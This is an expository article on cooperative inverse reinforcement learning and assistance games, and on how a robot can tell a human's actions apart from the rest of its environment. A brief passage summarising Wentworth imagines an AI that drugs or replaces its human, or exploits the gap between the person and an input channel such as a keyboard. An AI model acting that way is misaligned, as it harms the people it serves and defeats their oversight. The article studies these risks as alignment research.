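# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the problem of telling the human from the rest of the environment

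## What cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing beforehand what the person wants. It is a game between two players, a human and a robot, where "robot" can mean any AI system. Both players share the same reward function, but only the human knows it, so the robot has to learn it from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the model as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting a machine to pursue the goals of the people it serves. Researchers now often call it an assistance game. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, use the two names for the same framework, though "assistance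 game" also covers versions in which the players see only part of the situation.

CIRL is meant to avoid mistakes in specifying a robot's reward. If a designer rewards a vacuum-cleaning robot for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. Such mistakes are easy to make because people are bad at writing down everything they care about. In CIRL, the robot's task is always to maximise the human's reward, which nobody writes down, and it gets better at this as it learns what that reward is.

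This assumes that the robot can tell what the human did. The formal model specifies in advance who the human is and which actions the human can take. A robot in a real house receives camera images, sound and button presses, with no labels marking which parts come from the human. How serious this problem is depends on exactly what the definitions assume.

### Decisions, hidden facts and beliefs

CIRL extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in AI for choosing one action after another. A kitchen example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates all the basic concepts. Someone is preparing a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes.

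A *state* describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here, it is how many units of each ingredient are ready. An *action* is something the decision-maker can do in one step, such as preparing one unit of an ingredient or doing nothing. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of reaching each possible next state from a given state and action. If one slice of bread in twenty lands on the floor, preparing bread adds a slice with probability 0.95 and changes nothing with probability 0.05. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the kitchen reached that state.

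A *reward* function assigns a number to states and actions, in this case 1 for the right meal and 0 for anything else. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a meal two steps away counts for 0.81. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

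A robot now joins a person in the kitchen who wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). The robot can't see which recipe the person wants. That recipe is part of the state, so the robot's problem becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the decision-maker receives observations that give some information about the hidden part of the state, and keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible value of the hidden part.

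Suppose the robot initially gives each recipe a 50% probability, and the person picks their first ingredient at random from those their recipe needs. If the person prepares tomatoes, the probability of soup rises to 100%, since no sandwich here contains tomato. Meat is less informative because someone making a sandwich starts with it half the time and someone making soup a third of the time, so the probability of a sandwich rises only from 50% to 60%.

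The belief is also all that the robot needs to remember. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) recounts the classic result that the best policy for a POMDP depends on the past only through the current belief. However, while ordinary MDPs have efficient solution methods, no known method for solving POMDPs stays efficient as the problem grows.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

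*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses an agent's behaviour to work out which reward function the agent is pursuing. This is the reverse of planning, which starts from a reward function and works out how to behave. Researchers usually write the unknown part of the reward function as a parameter θ. In the kitchen example, θ is the recipe.

Behaviour alone does not determine θ, because many reward functions are compatible with the same actions. Hadfield-Menell notes that even unlimited data will not identify the right one without some assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. That assumption is the *human policy*, the probability of each human action in each situation for each value of θ. Early IRL methods assumed a perfect expert who always takes a best action. The usual assumption today is *noisily rational* or Boltzmann behaviour, in which the person takes action a with probability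 proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)), so better actions are more likely. β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the person becomes more likely to choose the best one. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives this formula from a short list of axioms and warns that the central axiom fails when some of the available actions are near-duplicates.

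Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in an obvious plan for value alignment, in which a robot watches people, infers their reward function with IRL, and maximises it. The first is that the robot would adopt the human's desires as its own. For example, it could correctly infer from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but it would then want to drink coffee itself, which is no use to them. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the standing goal of getting the human what the human wants.

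The second flaw, which is harder to repair, is that IRL assumes the human does the task efficiently, as if no robot were there. Efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. A person who makes a quick cup of coffee does not show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A person who wants help later would slow down and point these things out, and a helpful robot would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL includes neither the teaching nor the questions, because the robot only watches the human perform the task.

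### The game

CIRL makes room for both by letting human and robot act in the same world for the same reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these items:

- **S**, a set of world states.
- **Aᴴ**, the set of actions open to the human.
- **Aᴿ**, the set of actions open to the robot.
- **T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)**, the transition function: the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
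- **Θ**, the set of possible reward parameters. The true one, θ, stays the same for the whole game, and only the human observes it.
- **R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)**, the reward function, which both players share.
- **P₀(s₀, θ)**, the prior: the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. Both players know it.
- **γ**, the discount factor.

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from the prior. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state and choose their actions, both receive the reward, and each sees the other's action. The transition function then produces the next state.

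The robot "receives" the reward in the sense that the reward scores its behavior, but it doesn't observe the reward, because its policy in this definition takes only past states and actions as input. If the robot could observe the reward at each step, it could often work out θ from that alone.

The game's definition includes the human's action set, Aᴴ, and stipulates that the robot correctly observes which of those actions the human takes at every step. The robot never has to detect a human action or decide whether something was one. Later versions change much else about the game but keep this assumption. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first and the robot replies within the same step. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change from round to round and allow the robot to see the reward. In both games, the robot still receives the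 human's action already identified as the human's.

### Updating the belief

Once the robot has seen the human's action aᴴ in state s, it revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

The new belief in θ is proportional to the old belief times the probability that a human with that θ would have acted this way. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Belief shifts toward the values of θ that made the action likely.

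In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot can then make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends.

Suppose the robot starts with a uniform belief over θ, and the human's policy is to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is above 2/3. The robot sees the human make two staples. Under this policy, the probability of that action is 1 for every θ below 1/3 and 0 for every other θ. Multiplying the old belief by these probabilities and rescaling gives a new belief that is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6.

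The robot gets no further information before it acts, and the reward is linear in θ, so it can act as if θ were 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes ninety staples.

A noisily rational human would have given the robot less information. If β = 1 and the human cares only about the two items being made, a human with θ = 0.1 makes two staples about 61% of the time, and one with θ = 0.9 still does so about 12% of the time. Seeing two staples therefore multiplies the odds of θ = 0.1 over θ = 0.9 by about five, but doesn't rule out either value.

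So the meaning of an action depends on the policy that the robot attributes to the human. The same example shows why the human would want to change that policy. An expert in the IRL sense makes whatever is worth most right now: two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only at exactly 0.5. A robot that expects such an expert copies the human's choice of staples, paperclips or a mixture, so the human's first move decides whether the final total is 92 staples, 92 paperclips or 51 of each.

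Now let θ be 0.49. The expert makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But that leads to a total of 92 staples, worth 46.92, whereas starting with one of each would have led to 51 of each, worth 51. By giving up 0.02 on the first move, the human gains about 4 overall. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the human should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Teaching increases the total reward, even though the reward function doesn't include it, because the robot will act on what it learns.

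"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also measures the benefit of teaching in less tidy problems. In its simulations, a robot watches a demonstration on a grid map and then has to collect reward by itself. The experiment used 500 randomly drawn reward functions and measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot given θ. With three features to learn about, regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after teaching demonstrations. With ten features, the figures were 16.1 and 4.3. The "human" was a program that was given the robot's learning method and used it to compute good demonstrations, so the results are better read as what an ideal teacher could achieve than as a prediction about people.

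Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which efficient behaviour cannot convey the human's goal. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. At a certain point the first shape requires the next block to go at the side, while for the second shape the side and the top are equally good. The human wants the first shape and puts the block at the side. A robot that assumes a perfectly efficient human reasons that someone building the first shape would certainly do this, and someone building the second would do it half the time, so the odds of the first shape only double. If the robot started at 30% for the first shape, it is now at 46%, and it goes on to build the second. Putting the block on top would have been worse, so the human has no move that leads to the right result. A robot that expects to be taught reasons instead that a person who wanted the second shape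 would have used the top to make this clear, so it reads the side placement as a deliberate signal for the first.

### One planner in place of two players

Planning for two players who each have private information is usually very hard, because each has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. CIRL is easier than the general case because the only private information is the value of θ, which the human knows from the start.

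Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to prove Theorem 1, which states that for every CIRL game there is a POMDP in which a single agent can achieve whatever any pair of policies could achieve in the game. The single agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, such as "if you want a sandwich, prepare bread; if you want soup, prepare tomatoes". The human then does what the rule prescribes for the true θ. The hidden state of this POMDP consists of the world state and θ, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θs.

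At least one optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The robot can discard its record of past actions if it has kept its belief up to date. The human's optimal policy also depends on that belief, because what is worth teaching the robot depends on what it already believes.

The reduction produces a very large set of actions. The kitchen has four human actions (three ingredients, or nothing) and two recipes, which makes 4² = 16 decision rules. Each rule can go with any of four robot actions, giving 64 options in all. With six recipes there are 16,384. Malik and colleagues reduce the set to the robot's own four actions by computing the human's best reply during planning. Their method also works for noisily rational humans. Hadfield-Menell reports that in a small version of the kitchen with three recipes, the planning time fell from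 395 seconds to about a tenth of a second. For repeated games, however, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best joint score in the long run, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The coordinator is a device for proofs. It chooses the policies of both players, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, nobody can program a human to follow a prearranged plan. The coordinator's problem is easy to confuse with another single-agent problem, in which the human's policy is fixed beforehand and the robot plans alone, with the human as part of its environment.

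## The human as a player and the human as part of the environment

The idea of treating the human as part of the environment is older than CIRL. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied software that helps a user whose goal it cannot see, for instance by offering shortcuts to the folder the user is trying to reach. Their model, the *hidden-goal MDP*, has most of the components of CIRL: world states, a set of actions for the user and another for the assistant, a set of possible goals, and a shared reward. The assistant sees the world state and all the user's actions, but not the goal.

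Unlike CIRL's, the definition also includes the person's policy, π, which gives the probability of each of the person's actions in each state for each goal. This policy doesn't have to be a good one, so the person can be clumsy or forgetful, but whoever sets up the problem has to supply π or a way of estimating it.

Because the definition includes π, only the assistant has decisions to make. When it considers an action, it has to predict the state of the world after its own move and the person's next move. π gives the probabilities for the person's move, so the assistant can treat that move as one more random event. Fern and colleagues describe this as a collection of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal. The assistant starts in one of them, chosen at random, without knowing which.

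Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that the key difference between the two models is that Fern and colleagues model the human as part of the environment, whereas CIRL treats the human as an actor in a problem that human and robot solve together. CIRL's definition lists the human's possible actions but not the human's policy, which is part of the solution, along with the robot's policy.

The distinction matters for teaching. If the human chooses a policy, the best choice is often to give up a little reward now so that the robot learns more. In a hidden-goal MDP, the modeller fixes the human's policy π, so the question of what the human should do doesn't arise. The human may still teach if the modeller wrote π that way, but has no incentive to.

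*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) again treated the human as part of the environment. It compared assistance with systems that first learn a reward function and then maximise it. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah said that the paper's models came from Fern's paper and the CIRL paper, and that the new work was meant to explain what was so good about them. In his description, the robot assumes that there is some true θ, which it doesn't know. The human, "who is a part of the environment", knows θ and behaves accordingly, so the robot can learn about θ by watching.

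His example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it first, ask Alice which filling she wants when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A system with separate modules for learning the reward and acting on it can't make this plan, because the question to Alice comes in the middle of the baking. A robot that treats Alice as part of its environment can make the plan, because asking her is an action like any other and her answer is an observation it can plan for.

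Some authors describe the human both as a player and as part of the environment. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, calls assistance a two-player cooperative game, and two sentences later lists as a key feature that the human and the reward parameters are part of the environment. The two descriptions are compatible because they apply to different problems. In the definitions of Shah and colleagues, as Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) restate them in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, the game has two players, each with a set of actions. A solution, however, is a policy for the assistant alone that solves the game *together with* a given human policy, so the human is part of the environment in the problem of finding the assistant's policy.

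### From the game to the robot's problem

The step from one to the other takes a single line of algebra. Start with a CIRL game and fix a human policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ). The robot is in state s and considers action aᴿ. It doesn't know what the human is about to do, but for any given θ it knows the probability of each possibility. The chance of ending up in state s′ is therefore an average over the human's actions:

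P(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

where the sum runs over all human actions aᴴ. Averaging the reward in the same way gives the robot's expected reward for each state, θ and robot action. The human's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. What remains is an ordinary decision problem with one decision-maker and one hidden quantity, θ, which is to say a POMDP.

In the kitchen from the previous section, a person who wants a sandwich starts with bread half the time, and one slice in twenty lands on the floor. If the robot does nothing, a slice appears on the counter with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. A person who wants soup starts with bread a third of the time, so the probability is about 0.317. The robot has to work out which of two kitchens it is in, and bread appears at a different rate in each.

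In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit Shah and colleagues with showing that the robot's best response to a fixed human policy is the solution of a single-agent POMDP, which they call the *assistance POMDP*. Theorem 1 of the CIRL paper also turns a game into a single-agent POMDP, but its coordinator chooses the human's decision rule at every step as well as the robot's action, which is why it had 64 options in the small kitchen. In the assistance POMDP, the human's policy is fixed and the robot chooses only among its own four actions.

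Inverse reinforcement learning fits the same pattern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that assuming an expert demonstrator means fixing the human's policy, and that many IRL algorithms amount to estimating the hidden θ for a robot that plays its best response to that policy. A noisily rational demonstrator follows a different policy from a perfect expert, but that policy is still fixed and the robot still plays its best response to it.

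### What gets lost

A human modeled with a fixed policy can still respond to the robot, because πᴴ depends on the state and the robot changes the state. If the robot has already sliced the bread, for example, the person moves on to the meat. But πᴴ itself doesn't change, so if the designer changes the robot's strategy, the human in the model keeps following the same policy, even where a real person would notice the difference and adjust.

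A fixed human policy can be accurate when the designer writes it down and become inaccurate because the robot relies on it. In the paperclip example, when the robot expects an expert, a person with θ = 0.49 does better by starting with one paperclip and one staple. The human in the assistance POMDP still makes two staples, because πᴴ prescribes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show more generally, in their Theorem 3, that in some games the human's best response to a robot that expects an expert is to stop behaving like one. They tell designers to expect this from users.

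Laidlaw and colleagues found some evidence that people behave a little differently when they have help. They recorded five people building houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The builders worked alone half the time and with an experienced player assisting the other half. The researchers then trained models to predict the builders' next actions. On the sessions with a helper, a model trained on people working alone had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 2.15, against 2.06 for a model trained on people with a helper. On the solo sessions, the model trained on people working alone did better, with 2.11 against 2.13. The differences are small and come from only 18 sessions. The helper was also a human, not a robot whose habits the builders had months to learn.

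The results from their finished assistant suggest that a fixed policy can be a good enough model of the human. They trained the assistant entirely against one fixed model of a human builder, a mixture of imitation and planning. In simulation, the assistant built about 26% of each house and reduced the number of actions the simulated human needed from 245 to 179. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. The task was short and players had little opportunity to develop a teaching strategy, so these results are better evidence of how well the model transfers to new people than of what happens once people adapt.

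Laidlaw and colleagues formally define the builder's policy as depending only on the state and θ. They justify this by citing the CIRL paper for the claim that some optimal human policy depends on nothing else. The CIRL result is a bit weaker, because its optimal policies also depend on the robot's current belief.

A model that treats the human as part of the environment can still capture some of the human's adaptation. Fern and colleagues' assistant starts by assuming that people are close to rational, then keeps re-estimating the person's policy as it watches and solves the new problem each time. It follows changes in the person's behaviour, but it doesn't plan for the changes that its own strategy will cause. Alternatively, the designer can write a policy for a human who learns, but the robot then has more to keep track of. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*,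 a retrospective on a project about robots that help people who are still learning, describes the hidden information as the human's whole belief state, which has far more dimensions than the θ of a typical CIRL problem.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues return to a model with two players. They give the human and the assistant separate learning algorithms, so both policies can improve rather than only the assistant's. They then compare the rewards the two collect with those of the best pair of policies in hindsight.

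### What stays in

The human no longer has a reason to teach, but the robot still does better if it learns by watching and asking questions, because the reward depends on θ and θ is still hidden.

Two things that the designer put in also remain. One is the human policy, which is now part of the transition probabilities. The other is the *action channel*, the input that the robot reads as the human's actions. The formula above removes the human's action only from the prediction of the next state. The robot in an assistance game still observes aᴴ after each step, so in POMDP terms the human's action has become an observation.

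The human's policy can be very simple. Turner and colleagues study a human who does nothing until a random moment and then announces the complete reward function. The timing doesn't depend on anything that has happened in the game, and a letter could convey the same information. They prove that the assistant can trust the announcement completely. The proof is short because the model defines this human policy as one that only ever outputs the true reward function.

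One of the small grid worlds used to test the idea contains a second human, a pink figure who paces back and forth and whom the assistant should avoid bumping into. This figure's steps are part of the environment, and nothing the figure does counts as evidence about the reward. The human whose wishes matter is the designer, who isn't on the grid. The people who wrote the model chose which human has which role, and nothing about the two humans' behaviour determines it.

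Fern and colleagues also show that any POMDP can be rewritten as a hidden-goal MDP in which the world itself contains no randomness, because all the randomness has moved into the person's policy. In their proof, the person sets the values of certain variables to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mathematics therefore requires little of the "person", who formally has a goal and a policy but here does only what a coin toss could do.

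### Three reasons for an open door

If randomness can move from the world into the person, it can also move back, and the robot's prediction of the next state won't register the difference. Suppose a robot watches a door and can't do anything but watch. Each morning the door starts out shut, and on 80% of mornings it opens. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | Chance that the person pushes | Chance that it opens if pushed | Chance that it opens if not pushed | Overall chance that it opens |
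|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant person | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| Sticky latch | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.8 |
| Draught | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |

The last column applies the assistance POMDP formula to a door. The hesitant person tries to open the door on four days out of five and succeeds every time they try. With the sticky latch, the person tries every day and fails on one day out of five. With the draught, the person never touches the door. After the averaging, all three cases give the same number, so a robot that sees only whether the door is open cannot tell which case is true, however long it watches.

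If the robot also has a separate, correct record of whether the person pushed, it can quickly tell the explanations apart. Only the sticky latch can leave the door shut after a push, and only the draught can open it without one. The hesitant person and the sticky latch still look the same on every morning when the door opens, so the robot needs a morning when the door stays shut to distinguish them. The chance that the door opens ten mornings in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

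A robot can predict the door without distinguishing the person from the draught, but it needs that distinction to infer what the person wants. Suppose it starts with a 50% belief that the person would like the door open. It models the hesitant person as pushing on 80% of mornings if they want the door open, and on 20%, out of habit, if they would rather have it shut. On that model, one open door raises the robot's belief to 80%, but if the draught opened the door, the belief should stay at 50%. The robot can't check the 20% by watching either, because θ stays the same for the whole game and the robot only sees how this person behaves with the goal they actually have. How they would have behaved with a different goal comes from the assumed policy.

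The belief update in CIRL avoids the problem by using the human's action. When the robot sees both the action and the next state, their joint probability is πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ). The second factor is the same for every θ, so it cancels and leaves only the human policy. The robot can therefore learn from a person's push on a door without knowing anything about latches or draughts. If it sees only the next state, it has to sum the product over every action the human might have taken. The second factor then no longer cancels, and what the robot infers about θ depends on its model of the door as well as its model of the person.

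The definition of CIRL includes a separate record of the person's action, and a robot that only watches can tell the cases apart only by using that record. A robot that could also oil the latch or shut the window would have other ways to investigate.

### The same action under two human policies

Even with a perfect record of the human's actions, the robot still has to interpret them. In grid-map simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the human to be. If the robot assumes that the human acts at random, it learns nothing from the actions. If it assumes that the human is nearly optimal, it expects the same path for many different goals, and the human can't signal which one is right. The robot did best with an assumption in between.

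Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work this out exactly. They stress that the change in the robot's belief depends on "the entire human policy", including what the human would have done with other goals, not just on the action the robot saw. In their block-building example from the previous section, the human wants the first of two shapes and puts a block at the side.

Take first the robot that assumes an efficient human who gives no thought to being watched. Let b be its initial belief in the first shape. Someone building the first shape would certainly use the side, and someone building the second would use the side or the top with equal probability, so the new belief is

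2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because assuming an even more rational human can't raise the belief any further. If b is below one third, the new belief is below one half, and the robot builds the second shape. This is why a robot that started at 30% ended up at 46% and built the wrong shape.

The other robot assumes that the human is teaching. To predict how a teacher would act, it imagines a person dealing with the first kind of robot, one that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose this person wants the second shape. With b at 30% and a moderate amount of noise in the imagined robot's choices (β = 1), a block at the side gets the right response about 54% of the time, and a block on top gets it about 88%, because it rules out the first shape. A teacher therefore puts the block on top to get the second shape, but has to put it at the side to get the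 first. As the teacher's rationality increases, the robot's belief in the first shape after seeing a block at the side approaches 100%.

One robot is 46% confident and the other is nearly certain, though both saw the same block in the same place and have the same prior and reward function. They differ only in the human policy they assume.

Which assumption works better depends on how people behave. Suppose 30% of them want the first shape. If they all teach, the robot that expects teaching always builds the right shape, while the robot that expects efficiency is right 70% of the time, because it always builds the second shape. If they all work efficiently, the robot that expects efficiency is still right 70% of the time, but the robot that expects teaching is right only 65% of the time, because half of the people who want the second shape put their block at the side without meaning anything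 by it, and the robot takes it as a signal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention earlier work that raised the concern that a robot looking for deliberate signals is more sensitive to errors in its model of the human. They reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, whether or not the model is accurate, and so gives people more control over the outcome. The example partly supports this. People who want the first shape always get it from the robot that expects teaching, but never from the other robot, whatever they do. However, the extra control helps only people who know how the robot will interpret their actions, and those who want the second shape but don't know about the code get the wrong shape half the time.

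## What the model takes for granted about human actions

The two robots in the block-building example disagree about what a block means, but both know that the human put it there. In CIRL, that knowledge comes with the game, but anyone who wants to build such a robot has to supply four separate things:

- the *identity* of the human: which entity in the world is the human player, **H**
- the *boundary* of the human: which physical events are **H**'s actions, and which are only the effects of those actions on tools and surroundings
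- the human's *options*: what **H** could have done instead, which is the content of Aᴴ
- the *reading*: a correct record of which action **H** took.

Ordinary household situations cause trouble for all four.

### Guests

Suppose Ana's household robot watches her visiting brother make himself a sandwich. CIRL models only one human, in this case Ana, so the obvious choice for the designer is to treat the brother as part of the environment. The transition function then has to predict changes that happen because he is hungry, such as bread being taken out and sliced.

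However, the brother's actions, unlike a draught or a sticky latch, are evidence about θ. If he asks for a glass of water, Ana would almost certainly want the robot to bring it. If he says that Ana wants soup tonight, he is probably right. But the robot can't use this evidence by estimating how likely Ana would be to act as he does. It needs a model of what Ana wants for her guests and of what her brother knows about her.

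The definition of CIRL calls **H** a "human or principal", so **H** might be a couple or a company. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest an extension in which the robot serves several humans whose objectives may compete. That would help if Ana and her brother owned the robot together, but the designer would still have to decide who belongs to the group, including hard cases such as a weekend guest.

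### Where the person stops

Suppose a friend texts Ana to suggest dinner. Her phone offers a ready-made reply, "Sounds great!", and she taps it. A digital assistant that manages her calendar has to estimate how keen she is.

One designer puts the boundary at the message, so Ana's action is the text she sent. Suppose that when people write their own replies, a keen person writes something this warm 90% of the time and a lukewarm person 10% of the time. An assistant that started at 50% now assigns a 90% probability to Ana being keen. Another designer puts the boundary at her fingertip, so her action is a tap and the phone's software is part of the environment. Tapping saves typing, so perhaps a keen person taps the button 95% of the time and a lukewarm person 60% of the time. Starting from the same 50%, this assistant ends up at 61%.

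Drawing the boundary at the message also gives 61% if the designer uses a human policy that describes a person with this phone. The mistake is to combine that boundary with a policy for people who write every word themselves. But a policy for a person with a phone can go out of date whenever the phone's software changes, even if Ana stays the same.

John Wentworth argues in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* that no boundary between the human and the rest of the environment is exactly right. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it acts on, with no fixed line between the two. Researchers mostly use the idea to explain why reliable AI is hard to design, but Wentworth applies it to people. He imagines an AI that infers what its operator wants from keyboard input. The keyboard is not the human, and while voice recognition might be a bit better, it will eventually run into similar problems.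 He writes that nothing in the world is "the entire output channel, and nothing but the output channel". He adds that making the AI uncertain about where the channel is won't help, because none of the candidates is the true one.

In some of his examples, the difficulty lies within the person. People often drink precisely to lower their inhibitions, which complicates telling an AI to ignore decisions they make while drunk. Many people play clicker games for hours while also wishing they would do something productive. An AI could drug a person, or even replace them, without changing the label an image-recognition network assigns, so defining a human as whatever the network labels "human" doesn't work either.

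The autocomplete example suggests that an inexact boundary can be good enough, at least for a calendar assistant with little power to interfere. Wentworth's argument is more worrying for a system that can exploit the difference between the human and the chosen channel. A commenter on the essay replied that AI systems will need common sense for most useful tasks anyway, and that common sense covers most of these cases. Wentworth answered that common sense helps only if the system has a reason to use it. A system whose objective refers to the keyboard may recognize that a cat is typing and still have no reason to prefer the human's input.

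The commenter agreed about systems of that kind but expected systems trained to follow instructions to be different. Wentworth doubted this, because the most accurate way to predict data collected at a keyboard is to model a person at a keyboard, including the person's mistakes. The commenter thought training would produce something simpler, a prediction of what the person wants, but conceded that this might not hold for arbitrarily capable systems.

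A plain CIRL robot is closer to the systems that worried both of them. Its belief update takes aᴴ as an input, and the designer has to choose which signal to use for it. Knowing about cats doesn't help the robot unless the designer also gives it a way to doubt that the signal came from the human.

### Reading the action

Wentworth gives the example of a cat that walks across the keyboard. Even if everyone agrees that Ana is the human and that her keystrokes are her actions, the cat's typing produces a false record of them. He adds that a filter that removes the cat's typing may also remove some confusing but important messages from the human.

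Steinhardt and Evans, in their 2017 essay on model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), discuss data that, unlike keyboard input, don't come as a list of events. IRL usually assumes that the data consist of pairs, each with a state and the action the person took in it, and that the transition probabilities are known. This is reasonable for an expert parking a car, because the car can record the steering and braking, and a simulator can supply the transitions. A YouTube video or a history book doesn't separate states from actions, shows only part of the situation, and often jumps forward in time.

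Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a video of two pilots flying a plane. Some of the actions are tiny, such as a nudge of the controls or a nod to the co-pilot. Then someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on what went on in the pilot's mind beforehand. A ready-made action classifier would build in an answer, and the IRL algorithm couldn't correct it, because it never observes the mental processes that connect rewards to actions. Steinhardt and Evans concluded that IRL needs curated data, such as logs of clicks and scrolling, but these contain little information about people who rarely use computers or about what people want from physical activities.

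Since then, engineers have got much better at extracting actions from video, mostly to train robots and software agents. Screen recordings are the easiest case. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes a system that recovers clicks, drags, scrolls and typing from unlabelled recordings, after training on other recordings with logs of mouse and keyboard events. The system in *Watch and Learn* (2025) compares two consecutive screens and predicts which of six things the user did: click, release, scroll, type, wait or move. So a log is no longer essential. But the designers still wrote the list of six actions, and the system would attribute typing to the user even if something else, such as a cat, had pressed the keys.

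For physical work, many researchers use video from cameras that people wear while working with their hands. *UniWAM* (2026) draws on about 5,000 hours of it, some with hand and camera movements that software reconstructed from everyday footage. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) describes action labels of this kind as "noisy pseudo-actions", because the tracking is jittery and objects hide the hands. Human video is still very useful for teaching robots. *ZEGO* (2026) cites a project in which average robot performance on 14 manipulation tasks rose from 20% to 53% as the amount of human video increased from a thousand hours to a million. A worn camera also makes it much easier to tell whose actions the video shows, since the hands in the foreground usually belong to the wearer.

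Ordinary video doesn't have this advantage. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), videos show what happened but often don't specify which action caused it. A popular approach is to have a system learn its own codes for actions, called *latent actions*. One network takes two successive frames and compresses the difference into a short code. A second network receives only the first frame and the code, and has to predict the second frame. If only one body moves, the code ends up tracking what that body does.

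In most real footage, other things move too. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested the method on simulated walking and running bodies, with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changing colours. The codes picked up the background motion. The researchers concluded that, without guidance, the first network "has no way of distinguishing" such noise from real actions. A better design made the codes eight times as accurate by one measure, but performance on the tasks remained poor. It improved by a factor of 4.2 on average when they added the true actions for up to 2.5% of the data during training. In similar tests, *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) reports that the standard method's performance fell by a factor of 2.7 with moving backgrounds alone, and by 4.4 with all three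 kinds of distraction.

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, found that a hint that takes much less effort to provide than true action labels gives much of the same benefit. Someone draws a box around the body of interest in the first frame. Existing software then follows that body through the video, and the training procedure ignores prediction errors outside it. On simulated bodies with distractions, the resulting controllers reached 36% of an expert's score, compared with 8% for the standard method and 57% for a method that uses true action labels.

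Whoever draws the box decides who the agent is. In principle, different boxes could produce separate streams of actions from the same footage, which would be useful in a house with guests, but Fechner and colleagues leave that to future work. Even with a box, it is hard to separate the person's actions from motion caused by the environment. They mention a commuter on an escalator, whose body moves through the picture partly because the stairs are moving.

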